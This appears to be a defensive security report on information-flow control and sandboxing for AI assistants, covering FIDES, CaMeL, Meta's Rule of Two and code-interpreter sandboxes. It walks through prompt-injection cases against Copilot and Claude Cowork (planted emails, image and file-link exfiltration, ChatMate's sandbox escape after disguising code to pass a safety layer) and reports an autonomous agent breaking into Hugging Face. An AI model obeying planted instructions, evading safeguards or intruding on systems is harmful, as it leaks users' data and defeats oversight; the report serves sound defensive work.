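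*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) developed the theory for ordinary programs. Most access controls restrict who may open a file but not where its contents go afterwards. A manager with access to the salary table could copy it into a file that everyone can open, and every check would pass. In Denning's model, each file or variable has a security class, and a flow rule lists which classes may pass information to which others. A result computed from several inputs may go only where every input may go.

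### Labels and the release rule

Designs for AI assistants usually give each item two labels, a set of permitted readers and a trust level. When the assistant combines items x and y, the result keeps only the readers they have in common and takes the lower trust level:

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

trust(x, y) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A document's permissions determine who may read it. For an email, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) counts the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, although someone may since have shown the email to others.

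Before the assistant sends data d to recipients R, the application applies a release rule. The version in Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, allows the release if

R ⊆ readers(d), or only trusted text influenced the decision to send d.

The second condition lets people share information with someone new. If Ana tells her assistant to send the salary table to an auditor who has never had access to it, the first condition fails, but the second is met because the decision came from Ana, so the assistant sends the table. An instruction in a stranger's email can't authorise a release this way, because the email's text is untrusted.

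### The salary table and a stranger's email

Suppose only Ana and the finance director may read the salary table. A job applicant emails Ana to ask for a particular salary, and the software labels the email untrusted.

| What the assistant has read | Permitted readers | Trust | May it write to the applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salary table | Ana, finance director | Trusted | Only because Ana asked it to |
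| The email | Ana, applicant | Untrusted | Yes |
| Both | Ana | Untrusted | No, unless Ana approves |

With only the email in its context, the assistant can reply by itself, since the reply can't tell the applicant anything new. Once it has also read the team's pay, the check blocks it from replying by itself. This holds even if instructions hidden in the email fool the model completely, because the check doesn't depend on the model. The assistant can still compare the applicant's request with the team's pay and show Ana the result, because she is allowed to read both. If trusted and untrusted sources had been searched separately, Ana would have had to compare them herself.

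The rule can also catch accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an assistant is working through Alex's unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't meant to see it yet, has asked about the figures. Only Alex may read a reply based on both emails, so the assistant can't send it to Marco unprompted.

This works only if Marco's email counts as untrusted. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to Teams allows any message that comes from a trusted context, no matter who will read it. A company that labelled all internal mail as trusted would therefore let the sales figures through.

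A link with a prepared prompt causes a similar problem. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, treats the user's messages as trusted, and so do the main systems related to it. If a link fills in a stranger's words as Ana's question, the system can accept them as authorisation to release information. The application has to label text from a link as untrusted, even though it appears in the box where Ana normally types.

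### Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

In an ordinary assistant, all the text is in one context, so a single outside email makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. In 2023, Willison suggested using two models to avoid this. A planning model takes the user's request and chooses which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, and the planner refers to the variable by name.

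Suppose Ana asks the assistant to summarise the applicant's email and send the summary to her manager. The planner fetches the email as variable 1, has the quarantined model summarise it as variable 2, and sends variable 2 to the manager. The program fills in the actual text at the last moment. Instructions planted in the email could spoil the summary but couldn't change who receives it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

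| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but the assistant can't answer from documents |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what a planned message contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
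| Dual model | A planner handles variables whose contents it can't see | Distort the quarantined model's output |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a short program that calls tools and other models | Change what a planned message contains |
| Context minimisation | The application turns the user's prompt into a query, then deletes the prompt | Reach the model through the search results |

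An attacker may only need to change the contents of a message. If Ana's plan is to search her mailbox and send the applicant an answer, a planted instruction can leak her sign-in code without altering the plan, by making the quarantined model put the code in the answer.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, published in March 2025, to close this gap. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

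1. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
3. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its contents and their tags, and allows or refuses it.

An answer containing Ana's code would have the same list of permitted readers as the code. The applicant isn't on that list, so a policy on outgoing mail could block the answer from being sent to them.

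CaMeL depends on those policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that without them, CaMeL keeps its two models but doesn't check the data at all. *SPA* (2026) argues more broadly that the guarantees of systems with detailed tags and separate rules for each tool hold only if somebody has written every rule correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information can go. CaMeL would also add an interpreter for model-written programs to an assistant that otherwise can't run code, although those programs can do little except call approved tools.

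### FIDES and what it costs

FIDES, published in May 2025, works without a generated program. It hides a search result from the planner only if the result's label is more restrictive than the conversation's, so the planner can still read trusted material directly. The planner can ask a quarantined model about hidden text or read the text directly, which brings tighter restrictions.

The planner can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to check her mail for meeting requests and put any in her calendar. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request, so the quarantined model may answer only yes or no. That one-bit answer cannot carry a planted instruction, so a policy can treat it as safe enough to act on.

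Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. When the assistants ran on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant with no checks, and 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the team inspected them and found no real breach.

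These attacks were standard, not adaptive. That matters less here than it does for a classifier, because rewording an email doesn't change its label. The labels are a bigger concern, because the team marked as untrusted every kind of field that an AgentDojo attack used, so they were almost certain to cover every attack. A company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from.

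The protection was expensive.

| Tasks completed with no attack (%) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary assistant, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With its checks on, FIDES had an average task completion rate 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected assistant's. The gap was 16 points on the office tasks, which are the closest to Ana's work. Only 5% of the office tasks required the planner to choose its next step based on what it had read, compared with about 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because several tasks asked the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule forbids.

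Some of the other failures came from GPT-4o confusing its variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably do better. FIDES also takes longer and uses more tokens, because every question to the quarantined model adds a step.

### Counting approvals instead of failures

Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the FIDES team, think this comparison is unfair to information-flow control. Real products rarely let an unprotected assistant act freely. They ask the user to approve each consequential action, so a better measure is how much the assistant can finish without interrupting the user.

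The team used AgentDojo and the model o3-mini to measure the share of tasks each design completed without interruption. An ordinary assistant that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%. Adding labels, so that it asked for approval only when an action broke the rule, raised this to 35.5%. FIDES reached 50.1%, and the team's new design, Prudentia, reached 59.1%.

Prudentia gives the planner the labels and rules, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, which is then treated as trusted. If a colleague emails Ana a list of ten things to do, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

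One endorsement is also riskier than one approval. If Ana overlooks a planted instruction in the email, the assistant can follow it without asking her again. The experiments don't measure this risk, because they assume people approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones.

### Early products

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026 as an experimental feature. It has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in the Copilot command-line assistant, and on labels in the server that connects AI systems to GitHub. The server labels files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private ones as private and trusted.

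Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges several limitations, the most serious being that the framework treats anything from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer connected Ana's mailbox and forgot the labels, a stranger's email could authorise actions, and the assistant could send her sign-in code anywhere. Microsoft is considering a stricter default. Wrongly treating unlabelled text as private and untrusted would only cause unnecessary refusals, which developers would notice quickly.

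The framework's confidentiality levels are also less precise than a list of permitted readers. A "private" label can keep the salary table off a public page, but it can't restrict the table to the finance director and exclude other colleagues. Microsoft's separate prototype for connecting other tools does support lists of named readers.

### When the assistant only answers questions

An assistant that only retrieves and answers can't send email or move money, so it has few actions to check. Ana is allowed to read everything it retrieves for her, so showing her an answer always satisfies the release rule. For this reason, FIDES normally checks tool calls but not answers shown to the user.

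That would have missed EchoLeak, which used a picture in the answer rather than a tool call. A quarantined model wouldn't have helped by itself either, because it could have written the picture's address into its summary, and the application would have displayed the picture. The application also has to check answers and treat every outside address in them as a recipient. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. An answer based on Ana's mailbox then couldn't contain such a link, however the stranger had disguised the data.

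The same check applies to page requests and web searches, where it quickly makes the assistant less useful. Suppose Ana asks about a colleague's email and then asks for the latest government guidance on sick pay. The email is still in the context, so the model's search query carries the email's list of readers, which doesn't include the search company. The query may say only "sick pay guidance", but the labels can't show that the model ignored the email when writing it. Ana's request can still authorise the search if the email came from inside the company, but not once the context includes even one outside email.

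Restrictions build up in this way because free text mixes its sources. Suppose Ana wants to post an answer in a channel with one colleague, who may read 90% of the passages that she can. If the answer draws on ten passages, the chance that the colleague may read all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%. After three questions and 30 passages, the chance falls to about 4%. If 5% of passages come from outside the company, about 79% of 30-passage conversations include at least one outside passage, and Ana's request alone no longer authorises the post. Passages on one subject tend to have similar permissions, so restrictions should build up more slowly in real conversations, but they still build up.

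The all-staff assistant has the problem from its first question, because correct labels on the past enquiries would block every useful answer, just as permission filtering would.

Researchers call this build-up label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in groups of cooperating agents, without running a language model. Each task had 20 tool calls, and they measured the share that handled sensitive information or followed a call that did. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing every message through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct connections.

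Dividing the work among more agents reduced the problem but added connections to monitor. In some layouts, the number of connections grew with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. For Ana, this would mean one agent for her mailbox and payroll files and another for the web. None of the layouts removed the problem, which is unsurprising because the simulation had no way to relax a label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs controlled ways to release information.

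### Separate labels for separate passages

The application can avoid mixing the passages by keeping each one in its own variable with its own label and having a quarantined model answer from one passage at a time. Ana could then share the part of an answer that came from the public leave policy, but not the part that came from a colleague's file. This works better for a question like "Which of these files mention parental leave?" than for one that requires reading several documents together.

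Another approach starts with the finished answer. The system works out which passages influenced it, then generates a new answer from those passages alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those passages, since the others were not in the model's input for the second run. This requires at least one more run of the model. The choice of passages may itself reveal a little about the ones left out, but far less than free text could.

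Labelling the answer according to the passages the model cites would be simpler but unsafe, because a planted instruction could make the model cite only the public leave policy while copying from the salary table.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses softer labels that estimate how much an answer reveals about each source. *GIF* (2026) makes such estimates for individual tokens. A strong influence isn't necessarily harmful, because the user's task may require private information, so GIF passes its estimates to a language model that decides whether to allow the action. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also has a checker for doubtful cases, which returns only "safe" or "blocked" because an explanation could leak private information.

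An attacker might fool such a checker, just as they might fool any other judge model. *Agent libOS* (2026) limits the damage by letting classifiers refuse a release or refer it to someone else, but never approve one.

### Short answers of a fixed type

The fixed answer types in FIDES can also loosen restrictions. If the quarantined model may return only yes or no, each answer reveals at most one bit, so a policy can let the planner use the answer in a web search without treating the search as if it contained the whole mailbox.

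But twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to convey Ana's sign-in code, so the application has to limit the total number of bits revealed in a conversation as well as the size of each answer.

An output type that keeps out instructions may still let secrets through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest checking that the quarantined model's output is a number, which prevents it from passing on a planted command. But Ana's sign-in code and the salaries in the table are also numbers. The application needs separate limits on what untrusted text can make the planner do and what private text can reveal.

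Even when types and labels work as intended, an assistant can leak data through its choice of action. Denning gives the example of a program that sets b to 0 only if a is 0. If b starts at some other value, anyone who sees b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. In ZombieAgent, the choice of web pages leaked data in the same way. FIDES guarantees only that private text doesn't flow out directly. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after a call that might have read something private.

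### Letting the user release information

Ana can always approve a release herself. The labels make this easier than approving an ordinary tool call, because the application can tell her exactly who would gain access. It can warn her that "This message would show the salary table to the applicant" instead of asking "Allow the assistant to send a message?" Attackers can't change the labels, so planted text can't prevent the warning from appearing. It may still influence other text on the screen. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a screen that resists this to future work.

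An approval should cover only what Ana has seen. If she agreed that the applicant could receive "information about salaries", a planted instruction might add more salary details to the next message. In Agent libOS, each approval works once, for specific content and a specific recipient, and lapses if the source documents change. Kolluri and colleagues likewise let users endorse a document as trustworthy but not mark it as free to share, because whether private information should be shared depends on the situation.

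These limits mean more questions for the user, who may stop reading them. The applicant could never have received Ana's salary table without her approval, but she might give it without reading carefully when she is busy. The labels also cannot stop the applicant from forwarding the message to anyone else.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Labelling every document is a lot of work, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a much coarser version that a developer can apply in an afternoon. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

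- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can use sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, somebody has to supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. In effect, the rule puts one label on the whole session, based on what the agent could do instead of what it has read.

Ana's mailbox gives her assistant A and B, so it has to give up C. While reading her mail, it could show her answers but not load outside pictures or contact arbitrary sites. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties once, in a safe direction. The assistant could first research a question on the open web, then permanently switch off outside communication and open the mailbox. Ana would get both kinds of information in one conversation, as long as the web research came first.

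The rule blocks some harmless actions that labels would allow. An assistant with access to Ana's payroll files couldn't automatically acknowledge an applicant's email, even if that email was the only thing it had opened. But developers don't have to maintain labels or worry about forgetting one. They still have to recognise every route that counts as outside communication, including pictures in answers, which are easy to overlook.

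Willison at first responded favourably, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). His own trifecta covers only stolen data, whereas Meta's third property also covers damage such as deleted files. In *Prompt injection* (2025), he then objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A (reading untrusted text) and C (being able to change things) as safe, although an agent with both may do harm without any private data. An exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

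One of the rule's creators accepted the criticism of the diagram, and Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The creator also explained that B covers every sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without B can't change anything that matters much to its user. On that reading, the rule is a minimum protection against the worst outcomes. Neither the Rule of Two nor a list of permitted readers would stop a planted email from making Ana's assistant give her a false answer about parental leave.

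## How these controls compare with sandboxes for agents that run code

Ana's assistant can find the salary table, but it may add up the figures wrongly if she asks what a 3% rise for everyone would cost. Language models are unreliable at long calculations, so many assistants have a code interpreter, a tool that runs short programs the model writes. Lahav (2026) explains in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that Microsoft 365 Copilot uses one to analyse spreadsheets, draw charts and process uploaded documents. A planted email can make such an assistant run a malicious program, so the interpreter needs a sandbox.

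### How a sandbox works

A sandbox restricts which other programs the code can detect, which files it can open, which credentials (passwords and access keys) it can use, and which computers it can contact. The application copies in the files a task needs and usually destroys the sandbox afterwards. If a hostile program deletes everything it can reach, Ana loses only a copy of the salary table.

Most sandboxes are containers or small virtual machines. A program in a container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the host machine. The kernel hides the host's other programs and files from it. Containers start fast and need little memory, but a flaw in the shared kernel can give a program control of the host. A small virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A program that takes over this kernel needs another flaw, in the software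 that simulates the hardware, to escape the virtual machine. Small virtual machines use more memory than containers and add some delay each time a session starts.

The operator can cut either kind of system off from the network. If programs need some access, such as to download software packages, the operator can force every connection through an egress proxy, a server that checks each destination against an allow-list. The network has to block every other way out, since a hostile program would otherwise bypass the proxy. With encrypted traffic, the proxy can normally read the domain but not the rest of the request, so it can't check what the program is sending or who will be able to read it at the destination.

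Copilot's sandbox combined several of these measures when Lahav examined it. The code ran in a container without administrator rights and could not look up domain names or reach other Copilot sessions. The local proxy refused every request.

### Threats with and without code execution

| Threat | What the attacker controls | What is at stake | Likely exit | Control that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
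| Hostile text in an answer or tool call | What the model writes | Everything the user may read | A picture, link or page request | Limits on what the browser and fetch tool may request |
| Hostile text in a saved file or message | What the model writes | Everything the user may read | A service that opens links in files or messages | Removing outside addresses before saving or sending |
| Hostile program | Code inside the sandbox | Files and credentials in the sandbox | The program's own network connection | A network block, and no credentials in the sandbox |
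| Destructive commands | Code inside the sandbox | Files the code may change | None needed | Copies or read-only access, and backups |
| Host compromise | The machine under the sandbox | Other sessions and the operator's credentials | The host's network connection | A separate virtual machine for each session, and a network block outside the host |

Hostile text threatens any assistant, whether or not it runs code. The risk of destructive commands mostly disappears without code, because an assistant that only reads can't delete or overwrite anything. Adding a tool for deleting email brings back some of that risk, and a sandbox around a code interpreter would not reduce it.

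Most of the risk of host compromise disappears too, but some remains. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models and datasets. The agent exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software, gained server-level control and collected internal credentials before the company contained it.

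A retrieval assistant's indexer also has to open the PDFs and Word documents that outsiders email to Ana. A flaw in the program that reads PDFs could give an attacker control of the indexing server before any text reaches the model, so the model's inability to run code doesn't prevent this attack. The indexer should therefore have its own sandbox, with only the network access it needs to collect documents and deliver their text.

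### ReLeak's three exits

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They are unusually easy to compare directly because the same kind of email reached the same assistant each time, and only the way data left the system differed. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, which grew out of the team that found EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts.

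All three attacks began when Copilot read a stranger's email while handling an employee's normal request. The email's instructions resembled legitimate ones, and Microsoft's protections against prompt injection missed them. Copilot then collected confidential information that the employee was allowed to read.

| Exit | Identifier | Date of Microsoft's patch | What contacted the attacker's server | Would a perfect sandbox have stopped it? |
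|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture in the answer | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 | Bing | No |
| A link in a saved file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 | Microsoft's background file processing | No |
| The code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 | A program in the sandbox | Yes |

Even a perfect sandbox, where a program could only calculate and return its results to Copilot, would not have stopped the picture from leaking the data through Bing, because no program was involved.

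The saved file would also have leaked the data when Microsoft's service visited the link inside it. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the leak could happen after the chat had ended. A sandbox is meant partly to hand over finished documents, so even a perfect one would let such a file through unless something else checked its links.

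Only the interpreter attack depended on a sandbox failure. A Python program sent the data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft had stated in its documentation that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

Turning off the interpreter might also have stopped Copilot from creating the saved file, since, according to Lahav, it makes PDFs by writing and running Python. But an assistant that can't run code may have a simpler tool that saves its text as a document, and a link in that document would be just as dangerous.

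The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore fixed the interpreter flaw within 50 days, but took at least 83 days to fix each of the picture and file flaws. This may be because a sandbox can refuse outgoing connections, while Bing and the file service need to visit web addresses for other purposes. The difference may also reflect how serious Microsoft thought each flaw was. It rated the interpreter flaw 8.6 out of 10, but in early December the other two still had no public record to compare.

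Cato knew of no customers who had lost data. It tested the three exits separately, so an attack that uses all of them at once is possible but undemonstrated. Its researchers concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so such a general verdict calls for some caution, but the picture attack supports it. Microsoft had closed SearchLeak's route through Bing by 4 June, and Cato reported another one no more than 11 weeks later.

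### ChatMate and the machine underneath

The security company Rubrik showed with ChatMate how an attacker could escape a sandbox that had no internet access. The attack began with a Word document containing instructions the victim couldn't see. When the victim uploaded it to Copilot, the instructions made the assistant run the attacker's code.

Copilot had a safety layer that judged the purpose of code before running it and refused programs that appeared to be exploring the sandbox. When the researchers disguised the same programs as something harmless, Copilot usually ran them, so protection depended on the sandbox itself. Content filters have the same weakness with disguised text.

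The sandbox then failed in stages. A setup mistake let the code gain administrator rights inside the container. With those rights, the code could contact a host service that accepted requests without checking who had sent them. Flaws in that service gave the attacker control of the host. Microsoft had cut off the container's internet access but not the host's, which the host needed to download software and communicate with the rest of Microsoft's cloud.

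The researchers looked for other customers' workloads and found none they could reach from the host. Microsoft's separation between customers therefore limited the damage to the victim's session, which was still valuable to an attacker.

At first the escape gave the researchers only the documents that passed through the sandbox. Lahav points out that almost none of a company's mail, files, calendars or chats do, because Copilot reaches them through other tools. An attacker could have copied a spreadsheet Ana had uploaded but would not have found her sign-in code. The researchers then sent instructions back through the connection into the conversation, and Copilot carried them out with the victim's permissions and returned its answers. An attacker could now ask for Ana's code, read the reply and decide what to ask next.

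The sandbox escape provided a way to send the stolen data out, but the assistant found that data through its ordinary ability to search on the victim's behalf. A stronger sandbox would have blocked that route without making Copilot any less likely to follow a stranger's instructions.

Rubrik reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the mistake inside the sandbox on 19 March and the route to the host in mid-April, and paid a $48,000 reward. The host flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8. Rubrik recorded its demonstration after the fix and had to simulate the connection to the attacker, but Lahav says the rest was real. Lahav got stuck while developing the attack and put it aside for about a month, so when Fiehler calls it relatively easy, that may be true only of using it once somebody has built it.

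A firewall outside the host would have been harder to get around, because an attacker who controlled the host could change any rule stored on it but not one enforced by another machine. The host needs to contact only certain Microsoft services, so the firewall could block everything else.

### When the sandbox works and the data still leaves

An attacker doesn't always need to escape the sandbox to steal data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, could by default contact only a short list of domains, but Willison described in January 2026 how PromptArmor still got files out. The list included an Anthropic domain that accepts requests to Claude and stores customers' files. The agent uploaded the victim's files to an attacker's account there, and the attacker could collect them later.

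The network filter had applied its list correctly. An audit would have flagged the domain because it stores data for many customers, including strangers, but the agent needed it. The filter needed to check which account would receive the files, not just which company. If the proxy had decrypted each request and replaced any access key in it with the user's own, the files would have gone to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't read them.

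Copilot Cowork had a stricter sandbox, meant to have no contact with untrusted services. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, data leaked through a helper outside the sandbox that moved files in and out. The helper had internet access and would request an address chosen by a program inside the sandbox, much as Bing requested the address of a picture in an answer. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that the flaw had been dealt with.

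In PromptArmor's demonstration, the hostile program came with a skill, an add-on containing instructions and scripts, that the user had found online. When the user asked Cowork to compare two documents, the skill's script produced a proper report and also opened a channel to the attacker, who could then search the user's mail, files and chat history. The attacker didn't have to persuade the model to do anything suspicious, because running the script was a normal way to complete the task. An assistant that cannot run code could still pick up hostile instructions from an add-on, but it couldn't run a hostile program.

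### Does removing code execution make an assistant safe?

Removing code execution most clearly helps when an attacker wants a lot of data. A program can compress and upload 200 million characters of personnel files in minutes. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, at four characters per token, would need 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days. It would also need about 100,000 web addresses of 2,000 characters each to carry the data, which somebody would probably notice. But the model could leak the 3,000-character salary table in less than eight seconds, using two addresses.

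This advantage disappears if the assistant can obtain download links that work without signing in, like those PromptArmor leaked through images in Copilot Cowork's messages. An application can prevent this by giving the model only links that open only for authorized users.

A program is also better than a model at disguising data. It can encrypt the salary table so that no filter without the key can recognise it. A model has to encode text as it writes and may make mistakes, as GPT-4o did in Rahman and Kim's tests, although six digits are easy for either to disguise.

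The difference in persistence is less clear. In Copilot Cowork, a hostile program could keep running in the background after the user pressed the stop button, and an assistant that cannot run code has no equivalent. But CoSnitch's instructions stayed in Copilot's memory, and Reprompt continued after the victim closed the tab, both without running code. Lahav considers Reprompt the closest known relative of ChatMate. The published account of Reprompt doesn't show an attacker typing any prompt and reading the full answer, as ChatMate's attacker could, so breaking out of the sandbox gave more flexible control. The basic loop needed only a tool that fetches pages.

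Without code there is also no interpreter to escape from, which removes everything ChatMate did to the container and its host.

ReLeak's other exits would remain, as would the fetch tool and any relay behind it. To see how much the total risk changes, suppose each of ReLeak's three exits independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The chance that at least one does is

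1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Suppose each exit has a 10% chance of a flaw, independent of the others. Removing the interpreter leaves two exits and lowers the chance that at least one is flawed to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. The 10% is invented, and real flaws may be related, but an attacker needs only one exit. If data can leave freely through pictures, removing the interpreter does nothing to protect Ana's sign-in code.

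Being unable to run code therefore doesn't stop an assistant from leaking short secrets or the salary table. It does more to protect large archives, the host machine and files that a program might destroy. An employer worried mainly about those would gain a lot by removing the interpreter, provided the assistant's other tools can't do the same damage.

Ana would lose some useful features but could still do the calculation she wanted. The application could offer a few fixed operations, such as adding up a column or increasing it by a percentage. The model would choose the operation and the column, and ordinary tested software would do the arithmetic. Ana could then calculate the cost of a 3% rise without the model writing any programs. An analyst whose questions are different every day would instead need a real interpreter in a well-isolated sandbox.

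### Controls that carry over

**Blocking network access by default** works for both kinds of assistant if the developer applies it to every component that can make a request. With an interpreter, those components include the container, the host and any helper that moves files. With Ana's assistant, they include the page that displays answers, the fetch tool and the service that processes saved documents. Microsoft's sandbox for Copilot Cowork blocked the program's own connections, but the file helper made the request instead. ChatGPT's containers had a similar gap in their shared package store.

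**Withholding credentials** limits what an attacker gains if the other controls fail. In a test of Google's programming tool Antigravity, a planted web page made the agent collect access keys for an Amazon cloud account. Willison advises giving coding agents only keys for accounts separate from a company's live systems and with strict spending limits, so a stolen key can do little harm. In a retrieval assistant, the application can hold the key to the document store and give the model only the retrieved passages. Ana's sign-in codes are also credentials, which is another reason to keep them out of the index.

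**Enforcing limits where an attacker cannot bypass them** matters more when an assistant can run code. Antigravity's file tools blocked access to certain protected files, so the model considered reading them with a command, which those tools did not control. Similarly, the attacker in Copilot Cowork could call the mail and file tools directly from a program. A rule that exists only in the assistant's instructions, or in one of its tools, would not have restricted that program. The mail and file services have to check permissions themselves, however the request arrives.

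An operator can **destroy a sandbox after each task**, along with anything an attacker left in it. For an assistant that cannot run code, the application can similarly start each task with an empty context and keep outside text out of memory, though documents already saved from the conversation would still need to be checked for outside links.
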